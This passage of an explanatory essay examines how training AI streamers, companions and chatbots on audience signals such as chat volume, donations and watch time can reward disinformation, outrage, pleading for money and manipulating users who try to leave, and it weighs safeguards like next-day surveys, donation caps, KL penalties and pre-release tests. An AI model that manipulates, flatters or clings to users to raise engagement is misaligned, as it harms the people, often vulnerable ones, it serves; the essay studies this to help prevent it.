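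The excess win rate in the table is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points. An excess of 7.5 points means the simulated audience chose the trained model 57.5 per cent of the time.

| Model and training | Excess win rate | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.4 | 3.97% | 1.69% |
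| Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, original | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.8 | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 5.53% | 1.37% |

According to the paper's abstract, a 7.5 per cent boost in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen with text feedback. The second is a relative increase, which sounds large because the original rate was so low. Disinformation rose by 3.1 percentage points, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test of 1,024. That is a serious increase, but more than 95 per cent of the posts still contained no disinformation.

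Llama produced less disinformation after training with either method, although the model became more popular with the simulated audience. Even after training, Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama. The paper reports an average relative rise of 71 per cent across the four changes, but the average absolute rise is only about half a percentage point. The relative average is so much higher because Qwen started from a much lower rate.

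Harmful content increased in most of the other comparisons. In the sales task, misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, though its win rate rose by only 0.08 points. In the election task, disinformation rose by 1.3 to 1.5 points. These increases occurred despite instructions to be truthful. The sales result for Qwen suggests that harm can increase without helping a model to win, so some of it may be a side effect of the fine-tuning. Training another copy on randomly chosen posts would help to distinguish this side effect from harm that increases because it helps a model to win.

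The news task measured disinformation, not outrage. In one of the paper's examples, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. That error would hardly make anyone angrier. The original model had given no death toll, so the simulated audience may have preferred posts with specific details, some of which the trained model got wrong.

The measure closest to outrage is populist rhetoric in the election task, which includes language that sets ordinary people against an enemy. After training, one campaign message changed from praising a candidate as a defender of the Constitution to attacking "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Both models already used such rhetoric often, and training on audience feedback made it somewhat more common. Its share of messages rose from 26.7 to about 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to between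 24 and 25 per cent for Llama.

El and Zou also tested real people, but only on sales pitches. People preferred the text from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent. This shows that success with simulated customers can carry over to human ones, but the study did not test whether real social media users would prefer the posts with more disinformation.

Engagement in this study also meant only a simulated choice between two posts. Nobody could reply, argue with other readers, get bored or unfollow the account. Like the earlier experiments on simulated thumbs-up ratings, the study is good evidence that training on approval can have harmful side effects, but it doesn't show how much outrage a live audience would reward.

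### From choosing posts to performing

Like YouTube's recommender, Facebook's ranking could make the posts available to it angrier only by influencing the people who wrote them, such as the Polish party's staff. An AI entertainer trained on the same signals would write the angrier material itself, without the misgivings the Spanish parties described.

A feed has an advantage over a streamer, though, because it can show an angry post only to people who are likely to respond to it. On a stream, everyone sees the same feud. Suppose an angry segment multiplies the messages sent by each remaining viewer by m, and drives away a share l of the audience. Chat volume then rises whenever

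m × (1 − l) > 1.

If the remaining viewers send three times as many messages, the feud increases chat volume as long as fewer than two-thirds of the audience leaves. Total watch time falls when viewers leave, unless the others stay long enough to make up for it. In the invented feud hour described earlier, fewer viewers sent more messages.

Donations are harder to predict. A feud could put off fans who give out of affection, the motive most of Neuro-sama's paying fans reported, but it could also bring in money from people who want their side to win. Because a few donors provide much of the income, the result might depend on whether two or three of them enjoy fights. None of the studies described here measured how outrage affects donations on AI streams.

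Advertisers and sponsors may avoid a channel known for stirring up abuse. But they would probably take weeks to withdraw, so a reward based on one night's chat would not include the lost income. A developer might end the feuds once sponsors complained, but by then the model would have learned to start them.

An AI streamer is also more exposed to blame than a feed. People who dislike an angry post can blame its writer, but a streamer speaks in its own voice and depends on viewers liking the character. Training on return visits therefore gives it some incentive to keep its insults playful. That incentive is weaker if viewers already share an enemy, such as a rival channel, because they may like the character more for attacking it.

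### Which signal is most likely to teach outrage?

Of the audience reward signals, chat volume is the most likely to teach an AI to provoke outrage. After Facebook heavily rewarded comments, posts became angrier, even as people spent less time on the site. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of YouTube news in South Korea and the United States, similarly links outrage to responses that take more commitment than a view, such as comments.

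Replies from the chatbot BlenderBot also became more controversial when Pang and colleagues selected the ones most likely to get an answer. The test involved private conversations, but it used text the model wrote itself instead of existing posts. A public chat adds an incentive for controversy, because viewers can also argue with one another, and every message would count towards the streamer's reward.

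Watch time is less likely to teach outrage, given that less divisive feeds shortened visits to Facebook and Reddit but lengthened them on X.

Personalisation may add to the problem. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which rankings that were both personalised and designed to reward engagement led people to consume more ideologically extreme content. A companion app could likewise send angry messages only to the users who respond to them, without driving the others away.

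## Safer rewards and limits on training

A developer can keep training a model on audience responses while rewarding outrage, clinging and flattery less. The options are to measure something closer to what people value, give some people's responses less weight, limit how much training changes the model, and test new versions for harm before releasing them.

### Asking people afterwards

A developer can replace watch time with a survey that asks a random sample of viewers the next day whether the show was worth their time, or whether they wish they had stopped sooner. A question about regret might distinguish a show that people value from one that is merely hard to stop watching, which watch time can't do.

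Social media companies already use surveys in this way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence with what people from seven large platforms said at a workshop. Five of the seven platforms were surveying users about individual posts or videos. Several had also trained models to predict the answers for items that nobody had rated, much as a reward model does. A random survey sample includes people who never press "like", and a few enthusiasts can't dominate it.

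The predictions are weak, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If a streamer used these predictions to choose the best of five possible lines, viewers' actual ratings would rise by about 0.2 × 1.16 = 0.23 standard deviations, a fifth of what perfect predictions would achieve.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and considered "worth your time" a low bar. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. After the same night with an AI companion, a user could give a favorable answer to "Are you glad you talked?" and an unfavorable one to "Did you stay up later than you meant to?"

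A companion can also influence users' survey answers. If the survey appears at the end of a conversation, training on it would favour being especially sweet in the last few messages. Asking the next day, outside the app, makes this influence harder. But an attached user may still rate the companion highly, and people who left in disgust may not reply.

### Rewarding return visits

Long-term retention reflects some harms that a short test misses. Facebook switched off some penalties on low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month these people were more active than other users, seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but it recovered and passed the comparison group's within three months.

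Few developers can wait two years for a reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest chose early signals to reward instead. The company's researchers studied people who had used the app on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 per cent of these light users made that change. Clicking on many things was a bad sign once the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen. Saving images was a good sign, as was following one related image to the next, which the paper calls a "rabbit hole".

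Pinterest then rewarded its recommenders for leading people into these deeper sessions, and penalised images that people opened and abandoned within about a second. In live tests on the home page, the new rewards raised time spent and the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. People also hid and reported fewer images with the penalty, which suggests that they liked the selection better. But the paper includes no survey of whether users were glad of the extra time or better off for it.

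The same method would have a serious flaw in a companion app. A user who goes from using the app one day a week to four may have found a good way to practise Spanish, or may have begun cancelling plans to stay in with the companion. Retention rises in both cases, so the developer would reward whatever behaviour preceded either change.

Rewarding a companion only for users who return without regret would help. Suppose 100 people try each of two companions. After a month, 60 still use the first, and six of them wish they used it less. The second still has 66 users, but 18 of them wish they used it less. The second companion has higher retention, but the first has more users who return without regret, 54 to 48. Some dependent users would not admit to regret, or would not feel any, so this measure would still count them.

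### Whose responses count

Capping each donor's influence on the reward can change what an AI streamer learns. In one hypothetical case, a streamer alternates between taking song requests and daring guests to do things.

| | Song requests | Dares |
|---|---|---|
| Small donors | 30 people giving $4 each | 10 people giving $3 each |
| Large donor | None | One person giving $200 |
| Total donations | $120 | $230 |
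| Total counting at most $20 per person | $120 | $50 |

Training on total donations would reinforce the dares, but training on the capped total would reinforce the songs for any cap below $90.

The large donor could get around the $20 cap by splitting the money between five accounts, which would put the dares back ahead, $130 to $120. The cap should therefore apply to a person's total giving over a month, and the developer would need to look for linked accounts. Platforms have a similar problem with users who organise to report posts they dislike. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some platforms limit how much such reports count, or have explored scoring how trustworthy each user is.

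Leaving payments out of the reward removes the AI's direct incentive to beg for donations. It also stops the reward from favouring people who can afford to give. But donations can still raise the message count when bots post messages thanking donors, so the developer would have to exclude those messages as well.

A developer could also give more reward when approval comes from different kinds of people. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments tended to be of higher quality if they drew engagement from a politically mixed audience. Suppose a feud gets 90 approving reactions from a streamer's regulars and 10 from newcomers, while a joke gets 45 from each group. Adding the two numbers favours the feud by 100 to 90, but multiplying them favours the joke by 2,025 to 900. Multiplying works less well if regulars and newcomers dislike the same outsider, because both groups may approve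 of attacks on that person.

Responses from children and people in distress should probably not count towards the reward at all, so that training does not reward a system for learning what keeps them talking. But these users are hard to identify. If 2 per cent of a service's 100 million users are in distress and a classifier detects 80 per cent of them, the other 400,000 would still be in the training data, and they would tend to be the people who hide their distress best. OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would not show advertisements to users it predicted were under 18, so at least one developer is already trying to sort users by age. It made no similar promise there about training.

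Excluding people from the reward signal doesn't protect them from what the model learns from everyone else. If adults reward a companion for begging them to stay, it will probably beg children too. Developers therefore need a separate standard for how the model should treat vulnerable users. They could use a scoring guide like those OpenAI has developed with more than 90 physicians to evaluate complex conversations.

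### A penalty for moving away from the original model

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when training makes a reply much more likely than it was in the original model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives an early version of the formula for language models. For a reply y to a message x,

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here r is the ordinary reward, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives this reply, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original or "reference" model gives it. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. A reply that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3λ points. The logarithm, averaged over replies from the model being trained, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)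 explains that developers usually apply the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word) and add the reward at the end of the reply.

In the earlier example, the streamer asked Sam for more money 30 per cent of the time, which earned $5 on average, against $2 for a simple thank-you. The policy with the highest adjusted reward has

odds of asking = (0.3 / 0.7) × e^((5 − 2)/λ).

The streamer asks 54 per cent of the time when λ = 3 and 37 per cent of the time when λ = 10, instead of almost always.

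The penalty limits how far the streamer drifts from the reference model, but not in which direction. The calculation would be the same if the $5 reply were a good joke, so a penalty heavy enough to prevent begging would also prevent the joke. If the reference model already pleaded with users, as Jessie did in the goodbye experiment, the penalty would make the pleading harder to remove. Meta's ceiling on predicted win rates also limits optimisation without identifying harm.

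The choice of reference matters if training continues for months. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the reference is most often a model trained to follow instructions, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer retrains the streamer every month with λ = 3, using the previous month's version as the reference. The share of replies that ask Sam for more money would rise from 30 per cent to 54, then 76, then 90. If the developer always used the original model as the reference, the share would stay at 54 per cent.

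Very large donations can also make the penalty ineffective. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough for a single one to dominate the total. If those extreme values are errors in the reward, users may be no better off than with the reference model.

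The streamer might have a line that it says once in 10,000 replies and that always prompts a $3,700 gift, the most expensive on one live-streaming platform. Saying it once in 1,000 replies instead would raise income by $3.33 per reply, with a KL divergence of only 0.0014. Asking Sam for money 54 per cent of the time raises income by $0.71, with a divergence of 0.12. A λ large enough to discourage the rare line would therefore stop the streamer from learning almost anything else. If the developer counted at most $20 per donor, saying the line more often would add less than two cents per reply, so there would be little incentive to do it.

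Kwa and colleagues confirm that limiting the size of the reward prevents this failure. The two open reward models they tested did not seem to have heavy tails, so the danger is probably greater with raw donations than with scores from a reward model. Their proof that training works well when tails are light assumes that errors in the reward are unrelated to its true value. They think this assumption is often false in practice.

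### Penalising changes in people

A developer could instead penalize a system for changing its audience. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a recommender would change its users' preferences before anyone deploys it. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model infers each person's preferences from their choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, and predicts how those preferences will change. The developer can then simulate a new recommender, feeding each predicted choice back into the model.

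They then train the recommender to do well by three standards at once:

objective = value under current preferences + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under "natural" preferences.

Natural preferences are those the person would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the recommender's penalty for moving people away from the two baselines. The table shows the results of a simulation with both weights equal to 1.

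| Recommender trained for | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Judged by users' initial preferences, the recommender trained for long-term engagement had slightly negative value. The penalties corrected this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. The sum of the three values rose from 6.33 to 16.05, partly because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

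These figures use the true preferences of simulated users, which no company can observe. When the researchers used their estimates instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher, but they estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17 when it was really 3.36. A developer using this method might therefore identify the safer of two systems but underestimate how bad the other one was.

The weights can also be too small. In the earlier attached-viewer example, always clinging earns 23.3 over ten sessions and always being pleasant earns 12. By the original casual viewer's standards, clinging is worth 9 and being pleasant is worth 12. Natural preferences give the same values if a viewer left alone stays casual. With all three standards weighted equally, clinging still scores higher, at 41.3 to 36. Both ν₁ and ν₂ would have to be about 1.9 before being pleasant scored higher.

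Choosing a baseline is even harder. Using people's initial preferences would penalise personal growth, and many people may start using a companion when they are unusually lonely, so their preferences then would be a poor standard for the rest of their lives. Random recommendations make some sense as a baseline for a feed, but a companion that replied at random would be useless. A developer could compare users with similar people who have no companion, or who have a plain assistant. The first comparison would count any new interest the companion inspired as a deviation, and the second would treat the assistant's own influence as natural. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines will penalise some harmless changes, and see the method as a cautious starting point.

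### Tests before release

Most tests are too short to detect dependency. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launching it. Some also keep a comparison group without the new features for six to twelve months. A company that makes AI companions could keep a similar group, and ask both groups about sleep, time with friends and failed attempts to cut back. This would measure the effect of the latest changes, but not the effect of having a companion, since both groups would have one.

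Average effects on wellbeing are likely to be small. In the experiments that the workshop reviewed, changes to ranking typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 four times out of five takes about 6,300 people in each group. If a new version made one user in fifty worse off by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would change by only 0.02, which would take about 39,000 people per group to detect. If the developer could test only the vulnerable users, 16 per group would be enough.

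Pinterest had a milder version of this problem. Its first penalty for quickly abandoned images improved the overall figures, but over a longer measurement period, less frequent users became less engaged and returned less often. Pinterest fixed this by setting a shorter time threshold for those users. YouTube took a more direct approach, testing a change meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 per cent of users most exposed to it, rather than the average user.

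Developers can start with simulated users, including lonely, suggestible or suicidal ones, because it would be unethical to deliberately give people in crisis a companion that might harm them. They can then compare the model's replies before and after training. The simulations should include situations where manipulation could earn the model more reward, such as a user saying goodbye or trying to cancel a subscription, because general tests of sycophancy missed the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. People would also need to check any automated judge, since the judges in that study failed to catch subtler manipulation.

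Outside auditors can run many of these tests, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they examined how companions respond to users saying goodbye. The tests can show whether a companion tries to keep users from leaving, but not why it does so.

### What developers say they optimise

OpenAI's statements on engagement have become firmer. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, though it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. When OpenAI announced plans to test advertising in January 2026, it said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Meta said openly that it was trying to increase engagement with its AI characters, and Pinterest counts time spent as a measure of success. OpenAI promises more restraint than either, but Meta and Pinterest have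 published more detail about what they reward.

The promise could mean several things, because a company can "maximize" a quantity as a company-wide goal, as a team's target over six to twelve months, as a test for launching features or as a term in the algorithm, as Cunningham and colleagues note. OpenAI could leave time spent out of its training rewards and still release whichever version keeps people using it longest. Optimising for return visits might also increase time spent without anyone aiming for it. At Pinterest, people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes typically came back about two hours sooner than those with shorter sessions, though that doesn't prove the longer sessions brought them back.

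Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want people to use ChatGPT more. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT advertisements says advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* notes that charging for clicks ties revenue to users' engagement. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that the pledge about time spent would be harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about advertising. OpenAI's account of its business model also cites record numbers of daily and weekly users. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has broken the pledge.

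Critics sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the New York Times investigation as showing that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to raise interaction rates. The investigation described in detail a choice between versions, made nine months before the advertising pledge, in which return visits played a part. The eight states that sued in October 2026 make a similar claim, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that they share the same lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common, so these are not eight independent assessments.

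OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's description of how it wants its models to behave in October 2026. The core values in that description include harm minimisation and human agency. Outsiders can check ChatGPT's behaviour against those values, but they can't tell from that behaviour whether the training reward included the minutes users spent with it. The internal documents that state attorneys general have subpoenaed are more likely to show that.

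### Never training on live responses

A developer could avoid most of these problems by keeping audience signals out of training. Taobao's avatar learned from a judge's scores in a simulator. Alibaba also tried using a judge's quality scores for a shopping assistant that suggests questions for customers to ask next. In *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound and whether it moved the conversation forward. Multiplying the scores meant that a catchy suggestion earned nothing if the assistant couldn't answer it.

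In a live test, the final system raised chat page views by 6.81 per cent and orders by 8.47 per cent over an earlier version trained with reinforcement learning. Quality scores and engagement also rose together across the versions the team tested. Rewarding quality is therefore compatible with a popular product, but the team did not compare the system with one rewarded for clicks, so we don't know whether rewarding clicks would have raised views and orders more. The team also made some use of clicks, since it first trained the model to imitate suggestions that customers had clicked on. It rewarded judged quality mainly because a new service has too few clicks to learn from.

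The drawback is probably greater in entertainment, because a judge can check whether a shopping suggestion makes sense but is much worse at predicting whether a room will laugh. One compromise is to pay a panel of viewers to watch recordings and rate them the next day. They would miss some of the excitement of a live chat, but would have no donors to compete with and no reason to provoke the streamer.

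Even if the training reward contains no audience signals, using them to choose between versions can put the same pressure on the model. Sun's team judged its versions partly by engagement and sales. As calculated earlier, keeping a new version only if it raises watch time would add about 0.4 standard deviations of watch time per test.

Using watch time only as a safety check may do little to prevent selection for engagement. If the developer accepts every new version unless watch time falls by more than half a standard deviation, watch time still rises by an average of 0.35 standard deviations per test, because the rule removes most of the versions that would have lowered it. If the developer rejects only versions that lose more than two standard deviations, the average increase is about 0.05. A company that wants to guard against a disastrous release without selecting for engagement should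 therefore set the limit low and withhold the exact figures from the people choosing between versions unless a version falls below the limit.
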